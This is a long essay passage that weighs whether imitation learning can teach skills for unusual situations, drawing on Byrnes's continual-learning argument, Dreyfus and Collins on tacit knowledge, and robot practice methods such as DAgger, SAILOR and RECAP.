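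He accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed. It could search through every possible program, including the learning program it was watching, and run the one that fitted. Real imitators are usually transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Training finds the best match among the things a transformer can compute, and he thinks these are very unlikely to include a different learning algorithm running for millions of steps. The practical way to find out what such an algorithm would learn is to run it, but then the machine no longer relies on imitation.

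Byrnes's argument matters more for unusual situations that take longer to master. He accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of learning in its activations, and perhaps everything that a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute. He also accepts that it can combine familiar things in new ways, such as picturing a fuzzy pink microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits, but he doesn't count this as learning. His argument therefore applies to what drivers learn over several years of sharing the road with robotaxis, but not to a new combination of familiar things on the road or to the first time a driver improvises a way out from behind an empty robotaxi.

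### Linear algebra from a textbook

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer, and Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

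The ideas in linear algebra build on one another. A student cannot understand eigenvectors until she understands matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. If the weights contain nothing about matrices, the first few layers have to work out what a matrix is before later layers can work with eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to get through the whole subject. The model starts the next token with the same weights, so it understands the book no better than before.

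A human student would also understand very little on the first day. But her brain changes as she studies, so by the third week she can understand a page that meant nothing to her in the first. The notes she has taken by then help her because her brain has changed too. On the first day, the same notes would have helped her little more than another textbook.

As Byrnes acknowledges, nobody has run this experiment, and his evidence is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would make sense if models could use a concept well only after it had appeared many times in their training data. He also thinks models do worst on large private software projects full of peculiarities that appear nowhere on the internet. Both points fit his view, but they would also fit the milder view that learning from context works but is less efficient.

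Byrnes says at the start of the essay that he is not claiming language models are stupid or that they could never scale to superintelligence. He also leaves aside how far today's commercial models still depend on imitation, and whether engineers could add continual learning to a language model by other means. In the discussion, though, he goes further than his title and says he thinks reinforcement learning cannot teach a model with fixed weights to learn continually either. His objection is then mainly to fixed weights, and it applies to imitation because engineers normally freeze an imitator's weights when training ends.

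### Notes as memory

Several readers answered that a language model can write things down. A model with 100 layers can take at most about 100 sequential steps to produce one token. But each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the bottom layer can use a conclusion from the top layer on the next pass. After 10,000 tokens, the model could have taken a million sequential steps. It might use the first thousand tokens to work out what a matrix is and write a clear explanation, then use that explanation to start on matrix multiplication.

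Letting the model write notes removes the limit on the total number of steps. Byrnes replies that the difficulty remains, because the notes are just more text. On every pass, the model has to make sense of the textbook and its notes together, using the same weights and 100 layers. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to it in one pass, he sees no reason why its own notes should.

His opponents think that notes a model has learned to write for itself could work better than any textbook. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for finding explanations that its own early layers can use quickly, and for trying another when one fails. A transformer also stores results it has computed for earlier tokens and reuses them on later passes, and one reader argued that this store can serve much the same purpose as changed weights. But the early layers can use only the stored results that early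 layers produced. Results from later layers can reach them only through the written token, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits.

The dispute is about whether notes exist that would bring a particular model up to date in a single pass, and whether training could teach the model to write them. Neither side has settled either question. The reader who argued the point in most depth thought that models at the time were bad at writing such notes, and that ordinary pretraining might not produce the ability. If pretraining does not produce it, the ability would have to come from reinforcement learning, so the notes would not make imitation sufficient on its own.

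### Putting documents into the weights

Another reply is that engineers can change the weights. They usually leave them fixed for good reasons, one of which Sutton mentions. Training a network on something new often damages what it has already learned. An adapter avoids some of this damage. It is a small set of extra numbers added to the existing weights, which stay unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

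Making an adapter normally takes a training run. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, describe a second network that reads a document and produces an adapter for it in less than a second. They trained this second network on a large collection of documents, with questions about each one, to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta+H_{\phi}(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

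Here c is the document, x is a question and y is an answer. The first probability comes from the original model when it is given the document. The second comes from the model without the document but with the adapter H_φ(c), which the second network generates from the document. KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. A low value means that the model with the adapter answers much as the original model does when given the document.

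The researchers, most of them at Sakana AI in Tokyo, worked mainly with a small Google model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In one test they hid a four-digit number in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The adapted model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times what the original model could read at once. On SQuAD, a standard reading comprehension test, it scored 82.5 per cent of what the original model scored with the passage in view. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* presents the work as a step towards the lasting memory and quick adaptation of living things.

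These tests show that a model can store facts in its weights very quickly, but not that it can learn a subject it could not otherwise understand. The adapter learns to reproduce the answers the model gives when it can read the document. If the model cannot follow the linear algebra textbook while reading it, it will produce few good answers for the adapter to reproduce. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that their adapters lead the model to treat every later question as if it concerned the document, which would be a problem for a system meant to accumulate knowledge over years.

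Later work has extended the method. *Internalizer* (2026) applies it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. With an adapter and only the true preceding text in its context window, the model correctly predicted 84.9 per cent of a document's tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This tests how well the model can recite the document, and the researchers had not yet measured whether the adapter helps with real tasks. *vSFT* (2026) is closer to learning on the job. It uses generated adapters to let an agent update its weights repeatedly as it works, in response to a supervisor's spoken or written comments. A cloned driver with something similar might retain corrections from one day to the next.

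Byrnes called the Sakana work "cool ideas" but did not accept it as real continual learning. He argues that if a proposal of this type did work, the learning would come from the code that updates the weights, not from the imitation that produced the original model. This is a fair account of where the learning comes from, although Doc-to-LoRA is itself trained by a form of imitation, in which the model without the document copies the model with it. That training still copies a model that has read something, not a person who is learning.

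### Records of learning

A more direct test of Byrnes's claim is to train an imitator on complete records of learning. Researchers have tried this with game-playing programs, using a method called algorithm distillation. They record a program's progress from its first moves to competent play, then train a transformer to predict each next action. They hope the transformer will learn how to improve, so that it can also get better at games that aren't in the records.

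Byrnes had read three papers of this sort and found none convincing. An imitator that reaches a good score faster than its teacher may have learned only the teacher's final strategy, much as someone can beat a video-game boss on the second try after watching a friend spend an hour finding its weak point. He proposed training the imitator on records that stop well before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether it goes on to play better than anything in them. He had found no paper that reported such a result. One reader defended a study in which the imitator seemed to outdo its teacher, but withdrew the claim after rereading the graph. The same reader thought other papers showed some transfer to unfamiliar tasks, so the question remains open.

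Records of human behaviour would make the test harder. The Waymo clips described earlier last nine seconds each, which is too short to show someone learning to drive. A log that followed one driver from her first lesson would show her behaviour changing, but it still wouldn't show what changed in her brain.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well machines handle unfamiliar situations. The first two versions used fixed puzzles. For the third, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation set out to build hundreds of new interactive environments that would test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out the goal. A test taker has to act to discover how an environment works and what counts as success. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes this as close to how people approach new problems.

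*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts every action a test taker uses to complete a level, including those spent exploring, and compares the total with a human baseline. It then averages the results across levels and environments to give a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A machine that completes a level only after many wasted actions therefore earns little for it.

A model normally takes such a test with fixed weights, so it can hold what it learns about a game only in its context and activations. A high score is therefore evidence that a model with fixed weights can adjust to what happens. Byrnes can reply that there is far less to learn in one of these games than in linear algebra, and that he has already conceded that such models can learn over short stretches. A high score may also partly reflect practice, since the foundation released a preview in July 2025 and developers could train their models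 on similar games.

A score on this benchmark, high or low, is much weaker evidence about imitation. Developers commonly train a model with reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict human text, and that later training may teach it to explore, keep useful notes and drop a plan that isn't working. To separate the contribution of reinforcement learning from that of imitation, researchers would have to test the same network on the same games before its reinforcement learning began.

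## The view that some skill depends on a body or a community

Sutton and Byrnes look for the missing ability inside the learner, but two older critics of artificial intelligence looked beyond the brain. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skill depends on having a body and caring what happens to it. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that much of what people know belongs to a community, and they pick it up by living among its members. If either is right, some skills may be missing from any archive of behaviour, however large.

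### Dreyfus on the expert driver

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how driving changes with experience. A novice follows fixed rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. Later she also goes by the sound of the engine. A competent driver leaving a motorway considers her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, then decides whether to slow down. An expert entering a wet bend feels that the car is going too fast and lifts her foot off the accelerator before she has thought about it. On Dreyfus's account, she has stopped using rules and responds to the situation as a whole, rather than applying the novice's rules more quickly.

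The driver needs a body because she feels the bend through her seat. Dreyfus also meant that a person's needs and concerns determine what stands out to her. The bend looks dangerous to the driver because she can be hurt, so she doesn't have to search a list of facts about the road for the one that matters.

From the 1960s on, Dreyfus predicted that rule-based programs would fail outside narrow, artificial domains. The rule "stop at a red light", for example, has exceptions, so a program needs more rules to decide when the exceptions apply, and still more rules for applying those. Expert systems later ran into much the same trouble he had predicted.

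According to Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Dreyfus became notorious for wrongly predicting that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. Grandmasters see the board as a whole, while a program had to search a tree of possible moves that soon became too large. But programs needed only a slightly deeper search, combined with an estimate of how strong each position was. Collins thinks the prediction was reasonable given what people knew then. Its failure still shows the risk of inferring what a machine can do from how people do the same task.

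Dreyfus was more hopeful about neural networks. In a 1996 essay on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he treated them as a plausible model of how past experience shapes what an expert sees. But he doubted whether they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples can be extended to a new case in many ways, and he thought people agree on the sensible one largely because they have similar bodies and needs.

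Suppose a white mattress falls off a van. A driver who has never seen this happen will still brake, though she would drive through a white plastic bag. The drivers in a network's training data had bodies and did not want to be hurt, so they braked for boxes and tyres and drove through bags and leaves. To predict their braking, the network has to sort objects roughly by the harm they could do, even though they can't hurt the network. If it sorted them by appearance instead, it might group the mattress with the bag. We can't use Dreyfus's argument to settle in advance how well sorting by harm would extend to mattresses.

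### A laser that would not work

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a new carbon dioxide laser that a laboratory in Quebec had built first. He recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* that everyone who tried to build one from written articles alone failed, ending up with something that looked like a laser but did not work. Those who succeeded had all been in personal contact with someone who had a working laser. Talking to a go-between who had not built one was not enough.

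Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain one difficulty in building the laser. It needed a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, connected by a lead to the upper of two electrodes. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. A long lead has a high inductance, which slows the rise of the current, and the laser needed a fast pulse. In laboratories with a working laser, the capacitor hung upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. Visitors copied the frame, which they could do without knowing anything about inductance.

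Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. People could state it but haven't, perhaps because they don't realise it matters or that others lack it. Physicists eventually explained the frame in terms of inductance. But Collins and Thorne point out that new unstated practices keep arising as a science advances, so the written record is always behind.

Imitation should capture this kind of knowledge fairly well. A video of a working laboratory shows the frame, which the circuit diagram leaves out, and a machine that copied everything would copy the frame too. But the video would not show why the frame was there. It would not show the failures either, because laboratories with a working laser no longer put the capacitor on the bench. If the machine then had to fit a different capacitor into a smaller room, nothing in the video would show that the lead had to stay short and that the shape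 of the frame did not matter.

### Riding a bicycle in traffic

Collins's second kind is somatic tacit knowledge, which is held in the body. His example is Polanyi's cyclist keeping her balance. He thinks science can explain this skill completely, and that the only reason people can't ride by following the formula is that they can't calculate fast enough. Computers can, so unlike Dreyfus, he sees no barrier to machines here.

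A log of the bicycle's tilt, speed and steering would leave out the pressure of the handlebars on the rider's palms and the sense of balance from her inner ear. Engineers can add sensors to record some of this. The Waymo clips already include the car's acceleration, which is part of what Dreyfus's driver feels through her seat. Missing touch data is a bigger problem in recordings of people using their hands. A video of someone picking up an egg shows where her fingers are but not how hard they press.

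The third kind is collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding safely in traffic also takes knowing unspoken conventions, which vary between places and change over time. A driver who flashes her headlights is letting the cyclist go first in one city and warning that she won't stop in another. Individuals only "borrow" such knowledge, according to a passage on Collins's book quoted by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010). Language works the same way, since no single speaker decides what a word means.

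Recordings of a city's traffic show a great deal of conventional behaviour but seldom show what other people would have tolerated, which a cyclist needs to know when she can't do the usual thing. Suppose a lorry is blocking the cycle lane and she wonders whether to ride on the pavement for a few metres. Hardly anyone does this in the recordings, but that could be because pedestrians object or because cyclists rarely need to.

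### Intentions and rejected options

Recordings of all three kinds of skill usually leave out intentions. For example, a recording of a car slowing before a junction may not show whether the driver is giving way to a pedestrian or looking for a house number.

Records of behavior also leave out what the person decided against. A driver who stays behind a parked bus because she has seen a child's feet under it may leave the same record as one who is in no hurry. The first driver would have overtaken if the feet had not been there, but a policy cannot learn this from the log.

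Weber and Taneja (2026) discuss this problem in *The Digital Apprentice*, which proposes software that learns a professional's way of working. They note that any finite set of observations fits many different accounts of what the expert was thinking, and that any single type of recording captures only part of what happened. They therefore restrict their system to work done in text. The system writes several drafts, shows the professional the one it ranks highest, and stores her correction or approval along with the drafts it passed over. These records include some rejected options, but only ones the system proposed, and they omit the many others an expert rules out without mentioning them. The small pilot measured other parts of the system, so it does not show how much these records help.

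### Skills that nobody can write as rules

Cheng (2026) gives a different explanation of why skill is tacit in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. The main example is Cook Ding, who skillfully carves an ox in a parable from the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones where he is cutting. The width of that gap depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has pressed and on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng calls these variables "continuously coupled", meaning that the best value of each depends on all the others and shifts smoothly with them.

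Cheng rejects Collins's explanation that people cannot calculate fast enough. Cheng argues that no number of if-then rules could capture a skill of this kind, because such rules divide the world into separate cases. On this view, a neural network can still capture such a skill because it stores what it learns in continuous numbers.

The argument about rules goes too far. Polanyi's r ∝ v²/α relates three continuous variables and fits on one line. The flight-simulator autopilots coordinated their turns with if-then rules. Enough rules can also approximate a smooth skill to any accuracy. Cheng lists seven variables for Cook Ding. With ten levels for each, a complete table of rules would have ten million entries, and with 20 levels it would have 1.28 billion. Nobody could write or use a table that large, but the obstacle is then the number of rules, which is the explanation Cheng set out to replace.

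Cheng also offers a proof that no set of readable rules could describe everything a language model does. Such rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models. But the history of expert systems shows only that the ones people built were weaker, and a much larger set of rules might have done better.

Cheng has better support for the claim that machines can learn skills from examples even when nobody can write those skills down as rules. People can't say how they recognise a friend's face, but *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that identifies up to 30 faces at once from numerical features that nobody can interpret.

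Examples may still not be enough, because they have to include whatever the expert was responding to. Suppose two moments in a video of Cook Ding look identical, but in one he feels gristle and presses hard, while in the other he feels none and presses lightly. Let x be what the video shows, z what only the cook can feel, and a his action. However much video it gets, a cloned policy that sees only x can at best learn

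$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(a \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

The policy learns an average over everything the demonstrator might have been feeling. If the knife meets gristle half the time, the policy gives pressing hard and pressing lightly a probability of one half each, so it will often choose wrongly. A force sensor in the knife could solve the problem if engineers fit it before recording the demonstrations. Whether a skill can be learned by imitation therefore depends more on what the recording contains than on whether anyone can state the rules.

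### When a community has not yet decided

Collective knowledge is also difficult to capture because it changes. Collins observes that a rule-based program stays fixed once someone writes its rules, while the society it describes keeps changing. He considers neural networks' ability to learn from new material a big advantage, but he says the developers of the original ChatGPT threw it away by ending its training data at 2021. A referee objected that later models update themselves continually, and Collins asked how they did it. Developers can also make a model's knowledge more current by retraining it or letting it look things up, at least where people have written the change down.

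Some unusual situations have no correct answer until people settle on one. When companies first put electric scooters for hire on city streets, riders tried the road, the cycle lane and the pavement. Pedestrians complained, the police stopped only some riders, and councils made rules. A log of people's behaviour from before the scooters appeared could not contain the answer, and one from their first month would include habits that people later gave up.

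This differs from Byrnes's objection because even a machine that could learn continually would need to hear the complaints, or at least see how people reacted, to find out what they had come to accept. A machine without that ability could manage if engineers kept retraining it on recent behaviour, but it would always be somewhat behind. The delay matters little for customs that change over decades, but it matters a good deal in the first weeks of something new.

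### Whether a language model can join in

One reply to Collins is that language models have been trained on more of a society's talk than any person could take in. His own work partly supports this. He has long argued that someone who spends enough time talking with experts can learn to speak as they do without being able to do their work. Collins spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and twice passed for one of them under questioning. He also thinks a person with severe physical disabilities can become fluent in a language through conversation, so he doesn't accept that understanding requires much use of the body.

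Collins agrees that language models come closer to taking part in a society than earlier programs did, but he argues that reading the internet differs from growing up among people. A small child learns from a few people she trusts, who call the same things by the same names every day. The internet offers all kinds of opinions at once, and the number of people who hold an opinion is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust.

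The internet also leaves out most speech. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor argued that their detectors could not work. One replied that it was professionally done, but they all decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity that they had long since dismissed. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another. They accept that a model might reach similar judgements from written sources, but say that a filter based on what is common in print would also reject good new ideas. Drivers publish much less than physicists, so even less of what they know is likely to reach print.

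Developers could train models on recorded speech too. Collins and Thorne expect this and think it could be dangerous, because scientists control who takes part in their discussions, and a model that listened to everyone would have no such control. They can also imagine a model joining a group of physicists and learning from their conversation, though it would lack the physicists' earlier training. So they object to how models learn now, not to machines as such.

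Collins and Thorne used the Monty Hall problem to show what models lack. A contestant picks one of three boxes. One holds a car, and the other two each hold a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 language models what a contestant should do if the game took place after the apocalypse. All 20 advised switching. All ten people who answered the same question considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case keeping the first box is better.

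The contrast is weaker than it looks. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four, two of them for giving no reasons. They had also just explained the ordinary puzzle to the respondents, which may have prompted them to ask what the apocalypse changed. And the question doesn't specify which prize the contestant wants. The models tested are now well out of date. Collins and Thorne expected later ones to pass within a year or two because people would have discussed the puzzle in print by then. Testing that explanation would require giving new models an unpublished puzzle. They had tried a variant of their own on ChatGPT, in which the goats defecate on the way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered perfectly, and they admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

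Collins and Thorne also claim that language models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of question. A recent result in mathematics is strong evidence against this. Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which had been an open problem. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines can contribute to fields where experts agree completely on procedure, and this result can be checked with a short calculation. But a cyclist can't calculate whether she may ride on the pavement to get round the lorry, and has to find out from how the pedestrians react.

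## The view that imitation is a start and practice must supply the rest

A cyclist can find out whether pedestrians mind her riding on the pavement by trying it for a few metres. Many robotics groups work on a similar principle. They use demonstrations to give a robot a policy that works some of the time, and rely on other sources for situations the demonstrations left out.

Their reasons are mostly practical. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reinforcement learner that starts from nothing can need millions of attempts. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), an announcement by a San Francisco robotics company, reports that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models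 on SO-101* (2026) tested several policies on a low-cost arm, with 20 attempts at each of four tasks. Two of the policies succeeded about a third of the time on average, and none sorted objects by colour successfully more than 10 per cent of the time.

One of the company's tasks is making espresso, which requires the robot to pick up a portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee, and lock it into the machine. If the robot grips the handle at the wrong angle, the problem may not become apparent until it tries to push the basket in. A cloned policy often gets stuck at that point, probably because the people who demonstrated the task seldom gripped the handle so badly. Engineers can supply the missing experience by altering the recorded demonstrations, having an expert correct the robot, letting it plan with a learned model, or letting it practise.

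### Altering the recordings

ALVINN, an early driving network, needed examples of steering back from the edge of the lane, which careful drivers seldom provide. Pomerleau (1989) describes training it on simulated pictures of roads. Later versions learned from a person driving a converted Chevrolet van.

According to a lecture from Interactive Systems Labs, the researchers made the missing examples from the ones they had. The program shifted and rotated the current camera image to make 14 more, showing how the road would look if the van were off-centre or pointing the wrong way. It then computed a steering direction for each one.

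This takes only geometry. Suppose the van is pointing straight ahead but is a distance d to one side of its proper line. One simple method is to find the curve that meets the line again a distance l further on, which has the radius

$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

If the van is half a metre too far left and has 20 metres to recover, it should turn right along a curve with a radius of about 400 metres.

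The 15 images replaced 15 older ones in a store of 200. A network trained only on recent images tended to forget earlier ones, and after a long right turn it would be biased towards turning right. To keep the store balanced, the program could discard the images the network handled best, or those with the most similar steering directions.

The method takes no extra time from the driver. But the new steering directions come from a formula an engineer can write down, so the method adds explicit knowledge and no further tacit knowledge. The driver's own way of recovering, which might be gentler on a wet road, is still missing.

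An engineer could do the same for the portafilter by rotating the pictures from the robot's wrist camera by five degrees and adding a five-degree turn to the recorded movement. This should help the robot line up its fingers before it grips. It would help much less once a crooked grip has jammed the basket against the machine, because the right movement then depends on forces that a rotated picture doesn't show.

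### Corrections from an expert

DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a 2011 method, gets the missing examples from a person. In the procedure IEEE's *Imitation learning* describes, engineers train a first policy by cloning and let it run. An expert then gives the action she would have taken in each situation the policy reached. The engineers add these situations and actions to the dataset, retrain the policy on all of it and run it again. After several rounds, the dataset covers the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, and theorists have shown that this limits compounding error.

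The expert has to be available throughout and may have a lot to label. The robots in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the company's announcement, take 50 commands a second and have 200 seconds to make an espresso. If an expert had to label every command, a single attempt could need 10,000 labels.

Labelling also cuts the expert off from the effects of her actions. A driver in a skid turns the wheel, feels what the car does, and then turns it a little more or a little less. If the policy is driving and she only records what she would do, her movements don't affect the car, so she doesn't get the feedback she would normally use to choose the next one. Even if she handles skids very well, she may be unable to say what angle the wheel should be at halfway through a skid when the policy is steering.

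Many groups therefore let the expert take over when the robot goes wrong, and train the robot on what she does until she hands back control. Amin and colleagues do this mainly for large mistakes. They warn that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts correct mistakes inconsistently. Corrections also do little to improve subtle things such as overall speed.

What the recording shows also depends on when the operator takes over. If she does so as soon as the robot has gripped the portafilter badly, the recording will show the robot putting it down and gripping it again. If she waits until the basket sticks, the recording may show only how to wiggle a crooked portafilter into place.

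Of the four sources, this one can add the most tacit human knowledge, because the expert uses her full skill in a situation nobody planned. If the handle came loose in the robot's grip, she could probably cope even if she had never seen it happen. But the recordings cover only what goes wrong while she is watching.

### Planning with a learned model

A robot could work out for itself how to recover from mistakes if it could predict the results of its actions and tell good results from bad ones. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) try to teach a robot both abilities from demonstrations and its own attempts, with no further help from people.

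Their method, SAILOR, starts with a cloned policy and lets it try the task. The researchers then train two more networks, a world model and a reward model, on a mixture of the demonstrations and these attempts. The world model predicts the next situation from the current one and a proposed action. The reward model learns to give high scores to situations from the demonstrations and low scores to those from the robot's attempts, so nobody has to describe what a good grip looks like.

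When the robot is working, the cloned policy proposes its next eight movements. The program tries out 256 adjusted versions of this plan in the world model and looks for the adjustment that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{h}R(z_{t+h})+\gamma^{k}V(z_{t+k})\right]$$

Here z_{t+h} is the predicted situation h steps from now, R is the reward model's score for it, and k is the length of the plan. V estimates the scores that would follow after the plan ends, and γ again makes later scores count for less. The robot makes the first movement of the corrected plan, observes the new situation and plans again. The researchers also periodically train the cloned policy to copy the corrected plans.

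Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door. It beat a cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations on every task, and the gap was particularly large when there were few demonstrations. When the researchers trained the cloned policy on more demonstrations, it stopped improving after about 100. It still did worse than SAILOR when it had 200, roughly ten times as many as SAILOR had.

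Unlike the cloned policy, SAILOR had also practised in the simulator, so the result shows that practice helped more than extra demonstrations on tasks where a failed attempt does no harm. Supporters of scaling could reply that the extra demonstrations were all of the same task, and that a policy needs variety more than repetition. Jain and colleagues expect that data from other settings would help a purely cloned policy even less, but they did not test this.

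The world model seems to greatly reduce the practice needed. A method that learned a reward but no world model could not match SAILOR even with five times as many interactions.

A planner that relies on a learned reward can find plans that score well but fail in practice, a problem called reward hacking. If SAILOR were prone to this, a wider search should make the problem worse. The researchers tried up to eight times as many candidate plans, and performance did not fall.

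If a robot using SAILOR gripped the portafilter crookedly, the world model might predict that the rim would hit the machine. The reward model should give that a low score, so the planner would prefer a plan that turned the wrist. But a world model is accurate only near the situations in its data, so the robot would need to have made similar mistakes before. An eight-step plan also ends long before the basket reaches the machine, so V would have to reflect the trouble a crooked grip causes later.

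### Practice on real robots

Amin and colleagues had robots practise on real coffee machines, laundry and cardboard. Their method, RECAP, starts with a large policy trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then trains it on demonstrations of the particular task. The robot then attempts the task hundreds of times. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator takes over during some attempts.

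The engineers use these results to train a value function, which estimates how many steps remain before the task is finished and gives a very low value to situations that usually end in failure. From this they calculate the advantage of each action:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t, r is −1 for each step before the task ends, and V is minus the expected number of steps left. The advantage measures the same thing as Sutton's δ, but over N steps instead of one.

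Suppose V predicts 60 more seconds as the robot reaches for the portafilter. Two seconds later the robot has a crooked grip, and V predicts 90. The advantage is −2 − 90 + 60 = −32. If the grip had been good and V had predicted 50, the advantage would have been −2 − 50 + 60 = 8. The crooked grip gets the low advantage, even though the basket doesn't stick until much later.

The engineers then retrain the policy on all the recordings, good and bad, with a label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. They mark every human correction as positive. When they deploy the robot, they set the label to positive, which makes the policy favour the kinds of action that turned out well.

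The table compares each robot after practice with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Successful completions per hour | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Up by about half | Over 90 per cent |
| Box assembly | About doubled | About 90 per cent for folding and for labelling |
| Espresso | More than doubled | Over 90 per cent, with failures roughly halved |
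| Mixed laundry, tested on button-up shirts | More than doubled | Below 90 per cent, with failures roughly halved |

For the T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds with no operator corrections, so the improvement came from practice alone. Box assembly took more attempts, with 600 unaided and 360 with operator corrections in each of two rounds. The robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round, but improved in the second.

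Practice can also remove a specific fault. Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt on the table in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97 per cent of the time.

The company tested the robots itself, mostly on tasks they had practised. It also filmed a robot folding 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home it had not been in before. That suggests the skill carries over to new clothes and rooms, but the evidence is weak because the film has no comparison.

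A later method makes practice much more efficient. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) keeps the large policy fixed and trains a much smaller network to adjust its movements at the most delicate stage of a task. The engineers tested this on driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a power cord and an Ethernet cable. The Ethernet task needed only 15 minutes of robot data, though training took two hours including resets and other delays. The length of the median attempt fell from 228 time steps to 66.

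People operating the same robot by remote control took a median of 146 steps, and half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than any of their demonstrations. The robot had therefore found a way of inserting the cable that was not in the recordings. However, these people were working through a robot's arms, and a person using her own hands might well be faster.

### Who decides whether an attempt was good

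One objection to relying on practice is that whoever rewards the robot has to recognise good work, and experts often can't put the standard for good work into words. For example, no rule determines whether a shirt looks neat in the way that the rules of chess determine who has won. In such cases, practice would need the same tacit knowledge that it was supposed to supply.

Supporters can reply that judging is often easier than doing. Most people can see that a shirt is badly folded even if they couldn't fold it better, and they don't have to explain what is wrong with it. In RECAP, raters judged several aspects of each attempt, and the researchers combined these judgements into a single label of success or failure. Hundreds of such labels can convey a standard that none of the raters could have written down. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that SAILOR does well with few demonstrations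 because learning to judge takes less human data than learning to act.

But a robot can only learn the standards that its judges apply. Amin and colleagues count an espresso as a success if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee. They don't judge the taste. A barista might notice that the robot had packed the coffee unevenly, but practice scored this way wouldn't discourage it. Gao and colleagues make the same point about washing a cup, since a robot can make all the right movements and still leave the cup dirty.

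Replacing human raters with a program is harder still. The failures collected for *WorldGuide* (2026) included missed grasps and objects released too early, and on real robots these often looked almost the same as successes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that combines two warning signals. One works well when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations, and the other when it repeats an action over and over or falls back on a default action that doesn't suit the scene. The detector caught failures early in simulated and real tasks. Such signals show that a robot is having difficulty, but they may miss a shirt folded smoothly with the collar facing down.

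In some situations, judging an action is no easier than deciding what to do. If a driver crosses an intersection safely after an officer waves, her safe crossing doesn't show that the wave was meant for her. Anyone rating the crossing from a video would also have to interpret the wave. And when people in a city are still working out where electric scooters belong, raters have no settled answer to judge by.

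### Unusual situations that practice can reach

Practice works best for unusual situations that the robot itself causes. A careful operator seldom grips a portafilter crookedly, but a half-trained robot does often enough to learn how to avoid it. Repetition also exposes the robot to small accidents. For example, flattened boxes sometimes stick together, so the robot picks up several and has to put the extras back.

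Practice is much less useful for rare events that have other causes. In a round of 600 attempts, a fault that occurs once in 100 attempts will turn up about six times, but one that occurs once in 10,000 has only about a 6 per cent chance of turning up at all. Engineers can stage a rare event, as they did with the T-shirt, but only if they already know about it.

Some failures are also too harmful to repeat. A robot can practise folding a shirt and drop it many times without harm, but developers can't let a car practise collisions on a public road, so they use simulators. Gao and colleagues note that even indoors, a failed attempt may damage something or leave the robot unable to continue.

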